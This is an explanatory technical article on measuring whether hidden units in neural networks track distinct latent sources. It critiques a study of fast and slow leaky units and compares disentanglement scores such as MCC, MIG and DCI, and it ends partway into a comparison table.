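# Whether hidden units in trained neural networks track distinct latent sources, and how to measure it

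## What does it mean for a hidden unit to track a latent source?

An artificial neural network computes its output from its input through one or more internal layers. The elements of these layers are called hidden units, and the activity of each unit is a single number at each step. Training adjusts the connection weights until the output suits the task. Normally nobody decides in advance what a particular hidden unit will respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards. One thing they look for is a correspondence between single units and latent sources, which are variables that help generate the input but that the network never receives as labels.

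*Learning Representations from Temporally Smooth Data* (Rahimi Moghaddam, Bu and Honey, 2020) uses the example of a face-to-face conversation, in which the features around the speaker's mouth change quickly while the outline of the face changes slowly. A video of the speaker records only pixels, but the pixels depend on both mouth shape and face outline, which are therefore latent sources of the video. A network trained to reproduce the frames might develop one hidden unit whose activity rises and falls with the opening of the mouth and another whose activity changes only when the head turns. Or it might develop two units that each respond to a blend of mouth and outline, and reproduce the frames just as well. Telling these cases apart therefore requires measuring the units, not just the quality of the output. Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues did this in a small network with fast and slow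 units, using synthetic data.

### Correlation and timescale

The usual measure of "rises and falls with" is the Pearson correlation. For a unit's activity h(n) and a source s(n), with averages h̄ and s̄ over all recorded steps n, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_n (h(n)-\bar h)(s(n)-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_n (h(n)-\bar h)^2\,\sum_n (s(n)-\bar s)^2}}$$

The correlation r ranges from −1 (a perfect negative linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect positive one). Its square, r², is the share of the unit's variance explained by the best linear prediction from the source, so a correlation of 0.9 explains 81% of the variance and a correlation of 0.5 explains 25%. Adding a constant to the unit's activity or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change r. Flipping the activity's sign flips the sign of r but doesn't change r².

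A high correlation means that each signal predicts the other well. A low correlation is harder to interpret because r measures only linear relationships, as Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. For example, if a source is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and a unit's activity is the square of the source, then r is exactly 0 even though the source completely determines the activity.

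Autocorrelation is the correlation of a signal with a delayed copy of itself. Suppose the face outline in a video changes to a new random value every five frames, while the mouth changes to a new random value every frame. At a delay of one frame, four out of five pairs of frames have the same outline value, so the outline's autocorrelation is 0.8. It falls to 0.6 at two frames and is 0 from five frames on. The mouth's autocorrelation is 0 at every delay of one frame or more.

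A signal's timescale is how long it stays similar to itself. Neuroscientists often estimate it by fitting a decaying exponential, e^(−t/τ), to the signal's autocorrelation and taking τ as the timescale. *Neural timescales from a computational perspective* (Zeraati, Levina and colleagues, 2024) reviews this practice. We need to specify which timescale we mean, because a source has a timescale, a unit may have a built-in memory with its own timescale, and the unit's measured activity has a timescale that depends on both and on the rest of the network.

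### A unit with memory

A leaky unit is a hidden unit whose activity is a weighted average of its previous activity and its current drive:

$$h(n) = \alpha\,h(n-1) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{drive}(n)$$

The drive is the input a unit receives from the layer below at that step. In the networks of Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues, it is a weighted sum of the inputs, with negative values set to 0. The memory coefficient α is the weight on the unit's past. A reset sets α to 0 for one step, so the unit's value depends only on the current drive.

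Let the drive be 1 for three steps and 0 for the next three, and start the unit at 0. With α = 0.6 the first step gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, the second gives 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, and so on:

| Step | Drive | α = 0 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.6, reset at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
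| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

The memoryless unit's activation matches its drive. The leaky unit's activation rises gradually towards the drive and falls gradually after the drive ends, so nearly half of the old signal remains at step 4, when the drive is already gone. The reset removes this remaining signal.

When the drive alternates between 1 and 0 at every step, the same leaky unit settles into an oscillation between 0.625 and 0.375, so a swing of 1 in the drive produces a swing of 0.25 in the activity. This memory damps fast changes and lets slow ones through, which is why one might hope that units with a large α will come to track slow sources.

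Slow activity is poor evidence that a unit follows a slow source, so one has to compare the activity with the source itself. A leaky unit with α = 0.6 that receives independent noise at each step has an autocorrelation of 0.6 at a delay of one step and 0.36 at two, so its activity looks fairly slow even though there is no slow source. A unit with α = 0 whose input is the face outline has activity exactly as slow as the outline, although the unit has no built-in slowness. Zeraati and colleagues point out that, in both brains and network models, the time constant fitted to a unit's activity usually differs from the one built into the unit, because connections and input also shape the activity.

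### Where the word "un-mixing" comes from

Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues looked for "un-mixing", by which they mean learning representations that "selectively track distinct latent sources". In the terms used here, un-mixing means learning a hidden code in which different units follow different latent sources.

The word "source" was used earlier in signal processing, in a problem called blind source separation. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) introduces the problem with two microphones recording a room where music is playing and someone is talking. Sound adds linearly, so each recording is a weighted sum of music and voice, with weights that depend on how near the microphone is to each source. This can be written as x = As, where x is the list of recordings, s is the list of sources and A is the table of weights, called the mixing matrix. The task is to find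 an unmixing matrix W such that Wx recovers the sources. The problem is "blind" because only x is known.

Independent component analysis, the technique Shlens explains, makes this possible by assuming that the sources are statistically independent. Without such an assumption, the problem is a bit like recovering two numbers from their product. In *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation*, Bell and Sejnowski built a one-layer network on this principle. They mixed five three-second speech recordings with random weights, making each mixture "an incomprehensible babble", and trained the network on single time points drawn in random order. After about 500,000 time points, on average 95% of each unit's output came from one voice, with a different voice for each unit, and they could not hear the remaining interference. The method also worked in all their other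 tests, with up to ten sources. Single units can therefore line up with single sources, at least when the mixing is linear and the network is trained to make its outputs independent. Hidden units in an ordinary network are trained for some other objective, such as reproducing the input, and it is much less certain that they will line up with single sources.

The five output units were not in the same order as the voices, and their signs and sizes were arbitrary. The first unit carried the first voice multiplied by −4.09, and the fifth carried the third voice multiplied by −3.50. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) explains that one can reorder, rescale or shift the sources, compensate in the mixing, and get exactly the same data. No method that uses only the data can undo those changes. They are harmless, and r² is a suitable measure because shifts, rescaling and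 sign flips do not affect it. Somebody must still decide which unit to compare with which source.

### Four claims that sound alike

"The network tracks the face outline" can mean any of these:

1. The outline can be decoded from the layer.
2. Some unit in the layer correlates with the outline.
3. That unit correlates with the outline and not with the other sources.
4. The network uses that unit to produce its output.

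Decoding is the least demanding test of tracking. In linear decoding, a researcher who knows the source values fits a weighted sum of many units' activities to predict them. A probing classifier is a more general tool, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a separate model trained to predict some property from the activations. If either succeeds, the layer carries information about the source. This meets the loosest concept of representation that *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes, in which an internal state represents anything in the world it statistically depends on, provided the dependence is not spurious. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. In the room with two microphones, a linear decoder trained to predict the true voice and music can recover both from the raw recordings, before any network has processed them, as long as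 the mixing can be inverted. Good decoding from a hidden layer therefore doesn't show that the layer has separated the sources, because it may have merely passed the mixture along.

A correlation between one unit and the outline is more specific, since it locates the information in that unit. But it doesn't show what else the unit responds to, because a unit that averages the outline and the mouth also correlates with the outline.

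Selectivity addresses that gap by measuring how much more strongly a unit is related to one source than to the others. Correlated sources make selectivity harder to measure. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety in which the red ones tend to be ripe. A neural response to colour alone would then correlate with ripeness too. Similarly, if a speaker tended to turn away while talking, a unit that depended only on the mouth would also correlate with the outline. Pohl and colleagues suggest holding the competing feature fixed, for instance by testing whether the response still differs between ripe and unripe apples when all of them are green. When the sources are independent by construction, as they can be in synthetic data, plain correlations are enough to measure selectivity.

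The claim that a network uses a hidden unit is different in kind, because it concerns cause and effect. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of 0. For the input 2, 3, 4, the hidden activities are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The third unit follows k perfectly and, if the three numbers vary independently, is perfectly selective because it has no correlation with i or j. But setting it to 0 leaves the output at 9, because the output gives it no weight.

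*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites similar findings in larger networks, where language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. It recommends removing or changing the information to see whether later computations change as expected. Pohl and colleagues likewise treat direct intervention on the neural response as especially valuable evidence that the information is used. Even a perfect correlation between a unit and a source would not show this.

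### Two codes with the same information

The gap between decoding and selectivity is the one that matters most for un-mixing, and two sources are enough to see it. Let s1 be the mouth and s2 the outline. Assume that they are independent and scale each to mean 0 and variance 1. One network has the hidden units

$$h_1 = s_1, \qquad h_2 = s_2$$

and another has

$$h_1 = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

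In the aligned code, each unit has a correlation of 1 with its own source and 0 with the other. In the blended code, h1 has variance 1 and its average product with s1 is 1/√2, so r = 0.71. The correlation is also 0.71 for h1 with s2 and for h2 with s1, and it is −0.71 for h2 with s2. Every r² is therefore 0.5, and selectivity is 0 because each unit correlates equally strongly with both sources.

The blended code still contains all the information about both sources, since adding the two units and dividing by √2 gives s1 exactly, and subtracting them and dividing by √2 gives s2. A linear decoder therefore scores perfectly on either code, and a later layer that takes weighted sums can too. The blended code is the aligned code rotated by 45 degrees, with one sign flipped, and smaller rotations give intermediate codes. If h1 = s1 cos θ + s2 sin θ, its correlations with s1 and s2 are cos θ and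 sin θ, and the difference between their squares is cos 2θ. At 20 degrees the correlations are 0.94 and 0.34 and the difference between their squares is 0.77. At 45 degrees that difference is 0, although decoding is perfect at every angle.

With more sources, the correlation between each unit and each source can be even weaker. For example, 64 independent sources can be spread over 64 units so evenly that every correlation is only 0.125 in absolute value, yet all 64 sources can still be decoded perfectly from the layer. In such a distributed code, a source can be read from a combination of units but not from any single unit.

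One can sometimes tell the aligned code from the blended one without knowing the sources. If each source is a coin flip between −1 and 1, the aligned activities sit at the four corners of a square, and the blended ones sit on the axes, at 1.41 or −1.41 on one unit and 0 on the other. But if both sources are Gaussian, the points form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Forré stresses that no cleverer proof will remove this exception. For such sources, the distribution of activities at single moments is the same for both codes, so any reason to prefer the aligned one has to come from elsewhere, such as the order of the frames in time.

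Blending also changes the timescales of the activity. In the earlier example, the mouth and outline have autocorrelations of 0 and 0.8 at a delay of one frame, and each blended unit has their average, 0.4. A researcher who sorted the units by the timescale of their activity would find two units of the same intermediate speed, even though one source is fast and the other slow.

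## Did networks with fast and slow units separate fast and slow sources?

Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues trained five kinds of small network on data with a fast, a medium and a slow source. In two of them, both of which had leaky units with a reset, the hidden units came to track the three sources in the expected order. But the design made this much easier, because each source had its own inputs and the reset rule seems to have tied particular units to particular sources before training began.

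The paper first appeared in December 2020, and a revision followed in May 2023 under a new title, *Consequences of Slow Neural Dynamics for Incremental Learning*. The design and results described here are from the 2020 version.

Building fast and slow units into a network is an older idea. *Sensorimotor Input as a Language Generalisation Tool* (2016) uses a Multiple Timescale Recurrent Network, which predicts the next step of a sequence and has an input-output layer, a fast context layer and a slow context layer. Each layer has its own time constant, and units with a larger constant adapt more slowly. Connections run only within a layer and between neighbouring layers, so the slow units connect to the input-output layer only through the fast ones. Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues instead put fast and slow units side by side in a single layer, where every unit receives every input. Because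 a slow unit in that layer could follow a fast source, it is interesting if it follows a slow one instead.

### Smooth data and category learning

The un-mixing experiment is the last part of a longer study of training order. Researchers normally shuffle training examples, whereas in ordinary experience one moment resembles the next. Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues call data "smooth" when consecutive examples are similar. They varied smoothness by showing a network one, three or five examples of a category in a row before switching to the next, and compared these orders with random order. The network adjusted its weights after every example. The data were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic patterns.

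The smoother the data were, the more slowly networks without memory learned. They learned fastest when each example came from a different category than the one before, faster even than with random shuffling, which produces some repeats by chance. The paper gives two reasons. Similar examples push the weights in similar directions, so a run of them poorly represents the whole training set. Longer runs also leave more time between appearances of a category, during which the network can forget it.

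Giving the hidden units a memory coefficient of 0.5 reversed the effect, so that smoother data led to faster learning. Adding a reset at each change of category helped further, and every smooth order then beat both random order and the order without repeats. Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues suggest that averaging over several members of a category strengthens the features they share and weakens those unique to each. To test this, they built a data stream in which consecutive items shared no features. Leaky networks learned more slowly than memoryless ones on this stream, with or without a reset.

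The leaky networks with reset also did better than memoryless ones when the test data had no repeats. The category then changes at every step, so the reset clears the memory each time, and the advantage must come from the weights. An LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to keep in memory, had the lowest error when the test order matched the training order. But it had higher error than the leaky network with reset when both were trained on runs of five and tested without repeats.

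In these classification experiments, the experimenters used the category labels to trigger the reset whenever a new category began, so the networks did not have to learn to detect the boundaries between events. Something similar happens in the un-mixing experiment, where it matters more.

### Three sources, six inputs, three hidden units

For the un-mixing experiment, Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues generated a stream with six numbers at each step, arranged in three rows of two. Each row has its own binary state, which switches every step for the top row, every three steps for the middle row and every five for the bottom row. Each number is its row's state plus uniformly distributed noise. The three states are the latent sources.

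The networks were autoencoders, trained to reproduce their own input, with six inputs, three hidden units and six outputs. An obvious solution is for each hidden unit to represent one of the three sources, but units that mix the sources can hold the same information.

The five kinds of network differed only in their memory:

| Network | Memory coefficients of the three units | Reset |
|---|---|---|
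| Memoryless | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| Uniform memory | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | no |
| Multi-scale memory | 0, 0.3, 0.6 | no |
| Uniform memory with reset | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | yes |
| Multi-scale memory with reset | 0, 0.3, 0.6 | yes |

They trained each kind 50 times from different random starting weights, using backpropagation, the standard method of working out how a small change in each weight would change the error. Here the calculation ignored the memory. To see what that leaves out, take a leaky unit that stays active and has had no recent reset, and let x(n) be one of its inputs and w the weight on that input. The full effect of w on the unit's activity is

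$$\frac{\partial h(n)}{\partial w} = (1-\alpha)\left[x(n) + \alpha\,x(n-1) + \alpha^2 x(n-2) + \dots\right]$$

because the weight also acted on earlier inputs, whose traces are still in the unit. The training rule left out all the terms for earlier inputs. With α = 0.6 the coefficients in the bracket add up to 2.5, so the current input accounts for only 40% of the total. The error to be reduced also depended only on the current reconstruction. No part of the training objective rewarded a slow unit for following a slow source.

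### The timescale-selectivity score

Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues measured un-mixing by computing the Pearson correlation of each hidden unit with the fast, medium and slow features of the data. In the multi-scale networks, the unit without memory should match the fast source, the unit with α = 0.3 the medium source and the unit with α = 0.6 the slow source. Their "timescale-selectivity" is the squared correlation for matching pairs minus that for non-matching pairs.

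Suppose the unit with the longest memory has correlations of 0.8 with the slow source, 0.3 with the medium one and 0.1 with the fast one. The squares are 0.64, 0.09 and 0.01. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives the unit a score of 0.64 − 0.05 = 0.59.

The paper describes the comparison in two ways that are not equivalent. The main text asks whether the slow feature correlates more with the long-memory unit than with the other units. The results caption compares the long-memory unit's correlation with the slow feature to its correlations with the other features. If all three units followed the slow source equally well and ignored the rest, the long-memory unit would score 0 on the first comparison and very well on the second. Un-mixing requires both that the slow source has its own unit, which the first comparison tests, and that the long-memory unit follows mainly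 that source, which the second tests.

The sources may also be slightly correlated. If the states strictly alternate between two values, as the word "switch" suggests, the correlation in absolute value is 1/3 between the fast and medium states, 1/5 between the fast and slow states, and 1/15 between the medium and slow states, because the run lengths are odd and the ups and downs do not quite cancel. The squared correlations are only 0.11, 0.04 and 0.004, so a unit that followed the fast state perfectly would score about 0.92 instead of 1, which is too small a difference to affect the conclusions.

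### What came out

All five kinds of network learned to reconstruct the input. The memoryless network and the two kinds with reset learned most efficiently. Only the two kinds with both memory and reset clearly separated the sources: each unit correlated more strongly with its matching feature than with the others. This result also held at a lower learning rate and on a second synthetic dataset.

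The error bars in the paper's chart of scores come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 50 values at random from the 50 runs and averaging them. These averages vary about a seventh as much as the individual networks do, since √50 is about 7. Short error bars therefore mean that the average score is reliable, but not that nearly every network un-mixed its sources. The runs did differ, and in an appendix Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues find that the more strongly a network's memory units correlated with the fast feature, the worse it reconstructed that feature. A strong correlation between the memoryless unit and the fast feature did not go with worse reconstruction.

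They use this finding to explain why the memoryless network ended with slightly lower error than the networks with memory. Every hidden unit connects to every output, so the slow units also feed into the reconstruction of the fast row, where they mostly don't help. In both kinds of network with reset, the error was indeed higher for the fast feature than for the slow one.

The noise probably adds to this penalty, because the network has to reproduce the noisy numbers rather than the clean states behind them. Suppose the two numbers in a row have independent noise. A memoryless unit that carries their average also carries part of the current noise, and the best reconstruction from it leaves an error of half the noise variance in each number. A unit that carries the clean state leaves an error of the full noise variance. So a unit that tracks its source more accurately can make the reconstruction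 worse, and low reconstruction error is not evidence of un-mixing.

The experimenters set the amount of memory in these networks, and the task required little of it. *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that can learn how much memory to keep. In those networks, training builds memory when the task's demand for the previous input is greater than the correlation already present in the input, and removes memory otherwise. An autoencoder has to reproduce the current input, which it receives directly, so its demand for the previous one is low. If this rule carries over from linear networks to these small nonlinear ones, training would have set the memory coefficients near 0 had they been learnable. The lower error of the memoryless network is consistent with this.

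### The sources were never mixed

Each of the six inputs here depends on one source and some noise, whereas each of Bell and Sejnowski's recordings contained all the voices. The sources are therefore already separated in the inputs, and a hidden unit that copied a single input would be perfectly selective, apart from the slight correlations between the sources.

Each hidden unit starts with random weights on all six inputs, so the network itself initially blends the three sources. Training could leave them blended, so it is informative that some networks ended up with an aligned code. However, these networks kept apart sources that were already separate in the input, whereas in a video of a conversation, no group of pixels is reserved for the outline of the face.

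One could easily run a stricter version of the experiment by training the same networks on six random weighted sums of the original six inputs. The sources would still be recoverable, because the mixing can be inverted, but no single input would follow just one source. The reset rule would also have to change, because it depends on a signal that carries only the slow feature.

### What scoring by position hides

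In the multi-scale networks, each unit can be matched to a source by its memory coefficient. This is not possible in the memoryless and uniform-memory networks, where all units have the same coefficient. Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues scored these units by position, as in the multi-scale networks, comparing the first unit with the fast source, the second with the medium one and the third with the slow one.

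For a memoryless network, the choice of which unit should follow which source is arbitrary. Its three units receive the same inputs, start from weights drawn in the same way and follow the same training rule, so chance determines which source each unit ends up following. Suppose that in every run each unit followed a different source perfectly, and ignore the small correlations between sources. A given unit would follow its expected source a third of the time and score 1. Two thirds of the time it would follow another source and score −0.5, because its correlation with the expected source would be 0 and its average squared correlation with the other two would be 0.5. The expected average score for fifty such networks is therefore 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 0.5 = 0, the same as for fifty networks that blended all the sources.

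So the low score of the memoryless networks doesn't show that they failed to un-mix the sources. They may have had an aligned code in some or all of the runs, but only one-to-one matching, which pairs units with sources before scoring, could reveal it. The position-based score measures only whether units with more memory track the slower sources. The multi-scale network without reset is a fair test of that, because its units differ in memory and the expected pairing is fixed in advance. It did worse than the same network with reset, so different memory coefficients were not enough on their own.

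The network with uniform memory and reset is harder to explain. Its units all have a memory coefficient of 0.5. If they also shared the same reset, they would be interchangeable, so their expected score would be 0. But this network un-mixed its sources by position, with the third unit following the slow source and so on. Chance can produce that order in one network but is very unlikely to produce it on average over 50. Something must have made the three units different from the start, and because they had the same memory coefficient, the reset is the only candidate in the published design.

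### The reset tied units to sources

The appendix on the reset bears this out. The rule compares consecutive inputs, and it clears the memory when their difference is larger than their average:

$$|I_t - I_{t-1}| > \left|\frac{I_t + I_{t-1}}{2}\right|$$

For positive numbers, this means one value is more than three times the other. Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues give an example of how it works, in which the memory of the long-memory unit resets according to the amount of change "in the slow-changing feature of the input". The reset of the unit expected to follow the slow source therefore depends on that source.

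The slow unit can only retain the past if its reset ignores the fast row. The fast row changes at every step, so a reset that responded to a change in any row would fire at every step and leave no memory. But somebody has to decide which row each unit's reset responds to, and that decision contains the pairing of units with rows that the score is supposed to detect.

The success of uniform memory makes sense if the other two units follow the same pattern. In that case, the first unit's reset responds to the fast row and fires at every step, the second unit's fires every third step, and the third unit's fires every fifth. The uniform network's memory coefficients, nominally 0.5 for every unit, then average 0, 0.33 and 0.40 over time, compared with 0, 0.20 and 0.48 in the multi-scale network with reset. With resets tied to rows, both networks therefore have a fast, a medium and a slow unit.

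The reset also raises the score by removing lag. Suppose a unit with α = 0.6 has ideal weights, so that its only input is the slow state, without noise. Some of the old signal still lingers after each change of state, so the unit's correlation with the state over a long stretch is only 0.81 (66% of the variance). With a reset at each change of state, the correlation is exactly 1. Some of the difference between networks with and without reset may therefore come from lag rather than from which inputs the units learned to respond to. Comparing the weights directly, or removing the memory after training and scoring the units again, would separate the two effects.

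The rule can also clear the memory when the state has not changed. If the low state is 0 and noise only adds to it, two successive low values will differ by more than a factor of three about a third of the time. This problem disappears when the states are coded as −1 and 1 and the noise is modest. The link between unit and source holds in both cases, because the trigger still comes from one row.

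A better test of the role of memory would swap the resets, so that changes in the medium row reset the unit with α = 0.6 and changes in the slow row reset the unit with α = 0.3. If the two units then swapped sources, the resets would be responsible for the pairing; otherwise, there would be much stronger evidence that the memory coefficients were responsible. The untrained networks would need scoring too, because memory and resets can give a unit some correlation with a source even before training.

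### The case for the result

Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues liken their result to a matched filter, a signal-processing device whose response has the same shape as the signal it is meant to detect. In their account, slow units extract slow features because averaging over time suits features that persist, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. After a reset, a unit with α = 0.6 that receives the slow row averages out the noise, leaving 52% of the noise variance on the second step of a run and 26% by the fifth, while the signal stays intact. The same averaging shrinks the contribution of a state that flips at every step.

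This could sort the units during training. A long-memory unit carries little current information about the fast row, so its output weights to that row do little to reduce the error, while those to the slow row are useful. Backpropagation passes errors back through the output weights, so the unit would then receive corrections mainly from the slow row and increasingly depend on it. This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of the reset wiring.

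The mechanism appeals to the three researchers, who are psychologists and neuroscientists, largely because it is simple. Backpropagation through time, the usual way to train recurrent networks, requires a record of past activity, and they consider it implausible for brains. Their networks use only the current input, the previous input and each unit's previous activity. The reset needs no labels in this experiment, and other studies have found sudden shifts in brain activity at the boundaries between events. Brain circuits also differ in how slowly their activity changes, so the researchers suggest that slow circuits may be biased towards picking up slow structure. The rule is local and needs no labels, but this doesn't answer the objection about wiring, because a brain would also need some way to link a slow circuit's reset to slow features before it had learned to recognise them.

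They describe the results as demonstrations of the basic phenomena and call for larger networks, more realistic data and a broader search over settings such as the learning rate. They suggest convolutional networks trained on video as one next step. They expect the method to work best where the important features persist from one sample to the next.

They also write that the un-mixed code gives a more meaningful description of the data if different timescales in the data reflect different generators. This condition holds in the synthetic stream, where each source has its own speed. But a speaker's eyes and mouth can both move quickly, and a difference in memory doesn't help a network tell two equally fast sources apart.

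## How should a unit's selectivity be scored?

The usual selectivity scores all start from a table with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each latent source. In the simplest version, each cell is r², the squared correlation between that unit and that source. Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues have three units and three sources, which gives a table of nine cells. The scores differ in what the cells contain and which cells they compare, and these choices can reverse which of two networks ranks as more selective.

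### Rows and columns

A unit's row shows whether it follows only one source, and a source's column shows whether only one unit follows it. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, call a representation modular if each unit carries information about at most one source, and compact if only one or a few units carry information about each source.

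A code can be modular without being compact. Suppose three units all have a correlation of 0.9 with the slow source and 0 with the fast and medium ones. Every row scores well because each unit tracks only one source, but all three track the same one, leaving no unit that tracks the fast or medium source.

If k(i) is the source paired with unit i, and K is the number of sources, the timescale-selectivity score of the 2020 paper is

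$$S_i = r^2_{i,k(i)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq k(i)} r^2_{ik}$$

This is the comparison in the paper's figure caption, which runs along a row. The one in its main text runs down a column.

If there are as many units as sources, the row and column scores have the same average over the whole table, because both versions add the matching cells and subtract all the non-matching cells with equal weight. For the three units that all follow the slow source, the row scores are 0.81, −0.405 and −0.405, and the column scores are 0, 0 and 0, so both average 0. The average can't be used to tell whether units blend sources or follow the same one. That requires the separate row and column scores.

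Subtracting an average is also lenient. A unit that blends two of three sources equally, with r² values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, still scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Subtracting only the second-highest r² gives 0. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, review a score of this kind called SAP, which takes the difference in r² between the best and second-best unit for each source. The same subtraction works along rows, between the best and second-best source for each unit.

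### Matching units to sources

Suppose each of three units has a correlation of 0.9 with its own source and 0.2 with each of the others. The squares are 0.81 and 0.04, so every unit scores 0.81 − 0.04 = 0.77. Now shift the units by one position, which gives this table of r²:

| | Fast source | Medium source | Slow source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Unit 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
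| Unit 3 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A position-based score takes the diagonal as the matching cells. Each unit then has 0.04 in its matching cell and an average of (0.81 + 0.04)/2 = 0.425 in the other two, so it scores −0.385, even though the units are as selective as before. One-to-one matching chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation, which here pairs unit 1 with the medium source, unit 2 with the slow one and unit 3 with the fast one. The score is then 0.77 again.

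Three units allow only six pairings, so one can try them all. Ten units allow 3.6 million, but standard algorithms for this "assignment problem" find the best pairing quickly. The average absolute correlation of the matched pairs is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|r_{\pi(k),k}\right|$$

where π(k) is the unit assigned to source k. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, already used mean correlation coefficients to check how well their method recovered 20 artificial sources. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering latent sources. Of these, 25 relied on MCC and 9 on R², the share of the sources' variance that a decoder explains.

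Matching picks the best of many pairings, so it raises the score even when the units are unrelated to the sources. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) reduces this bias by choosing the pairing on one half of the test data and computing the correlations on the other half. It also applies MCC to data with unknown sources by matching the units of two networks trained from different random starting points. A high value then means that training reliably produces similar units, but those units may not track the true sources.

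With matching, the score tests only whether each source has its own unit and no longer tests the prediction that units with longer memory follow slower sources.

### The mutual information gap

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing a unit's activity reduces the uncertainty about a source. It is 0 only if the two are independent, so unlike r it can pick up a relationship of any shape. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, used it to define the mutual information gap, or MIG:

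$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(h_{j(k)};s_k)-\max_{j\neq j(k)} I(h_j;s_k)}{H(s_k)}$$

Here I is mutual information, j(k) is the unit with the most information about source k, and H is the source's entropy, the number of bits needed to specify it. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest mutual information because in a rotated code several units can each carry a fair amount of information about the same source. The subtraction also penalises redundancy, since the gap is 0 when the two most informative units are identical.

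MIG compares cells only down columns, so it can miss a unit that carries several sources. Let s1 and s2 be independent coin flips between −1 and 1, let h1 = 2s1 + s2, and let h2 always be 0. Each of h1's four possible values (−3, −1, 1 and 3) determines both coins. Because h1 is fully informative about each source and h2 has no information about either, MIG is 1, its maximum, even though h1 blends the sources. This also happens in trained networks. In *FAVAE* (2019), strong pressure to compress a simple dataset gathered all the sources in one unit and made MIG large. MIG-sup, a companion score described by Carbonneau and colleagues, takes the gap along rows instead, so it gives h1 a score of 0.

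Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score also works along rows. For each unit, it sums the squared information about every source except the best one, divides by K − 1 times the square of the highest value, and subtracts the result from 1. The score is lenient when there are many sources. For example, a unit with equal information about two of ten sources and none about the rest scores 1 − 1/9 = 0.89. Carbonneau and colleagues found the score too optimistic in most of their experiments, because dividing by the highest value makes even a nearly uninformative unit look selective.

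Mutual information is also harder to estimate than a correlation. Researchers often sort the values into bins and count how often each combination occurs. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), for example, uses 10,000 points and 20 bins. The number of bins affects the score. For Gaussian variables, correlations of 0.9 and 0.2 correspond to 1.20 and 0.03 bits of mutual information. With 20 equally likely bins, the source's entropy is 4.32 bits, so the three units of the worked example have a MIG of at most 0.28. With two bins, their MIG is 0.39. Quite selective units can therefore have a MIG that looks low.

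### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, fill the table differently. They train one regression per source to predict it from all the units, and record how important each unit is for the prediction. In a linear regression, the importance R of unit i for source j is the absolute value of its weight. Dividing by the row total turns a unit's importances into shares, and the disentanglement score measures how concentrated these shares are:

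$$P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

D is 1 if a unit matters for only one source and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The completeness score applies the same formula to each column, with the number of units as the base of the logarithm. Disentanglement thus corresponds to modularity and completeness to compactness. The overall disentanglement score weights units by their total importance, so dead units, which predict nothing, hardly affect it. Informativeness is the prediction error of the regressions.

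These scores depend on the type of regression. Eastwood and Williams used either lasso, a linear regression that pushes less useful weights towards 0, or random forests, which average many decision trees. They tested networks with ten units on images of a teapot, each generated from two viewing angles and three colour values. One of these networks, a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder with noisy hidden units), had a disentanglement score of 0.67 with lasso and 0.86 with random forests.

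The scores can also mislead when the regressions fail. Carbonneau and colleagues found that units of pure noise scored over 0.3 on disentanglement and completeness when the regressions used lasso. Lasso leaves a few random weights, and both scores depend only on the weights' relative sizes. The third score, prediction error, reveals the problem, so the three are best read together.

### Four codes compared

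To see how much the scores disagree, take independent Gaussian sources and four codes: a perfectly aligned one, the three units with correlations of 0.9 and 0.2, and the two-unit code of the first section rotated by 20 and by 45 degrees. Assume that the three units have independent noise, and use ordinary linear regression for disentanglement:

| Code | r² difference | MCC | MIG (20 bins) | Disentanglement | Linear decoding (R²) |
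|---|---|---|---|---|---|
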